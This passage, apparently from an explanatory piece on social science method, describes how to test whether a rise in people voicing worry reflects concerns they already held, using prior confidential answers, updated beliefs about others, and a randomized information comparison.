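- most of the new speakers had said in confidence, before the trigger, that they were already worried;
- the new speakers had raised their estimates of how many others were worried before they spoke;
- people whom the researchers had told the true figure, chosen at random, spoke up sooner than people who hadn't been told;
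- speaking kept spreading after news coverage of the trigger had died down.

The first condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose the share of the 2,000 people who have voiced a worry rises from 20% to 35%, adding 300 new speakers. If half of the people who had kept quiet were already worried, about 150 of the 300 would have been worried beforehand even if earlier worry were unrelated to speaking. A count of 160 would therefore be very weak evidence that people were voicing old concerns, whereas 270 would be strong evidence. News could also prompt people to mention old concerns, so the researchers also need the random comparison.

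If people were instead responding to news, those who hadn't been worried would become worried, talk would rise and fall with the coverage, and those who had been told the true figure would behave like everyone else. If the numbers discouraged people from speaking, the forecast would have failed even if concern had risen sharply for some other reason.

To apply this test to September 2026, we would need answers from August, given by the same people who were asked again in October.
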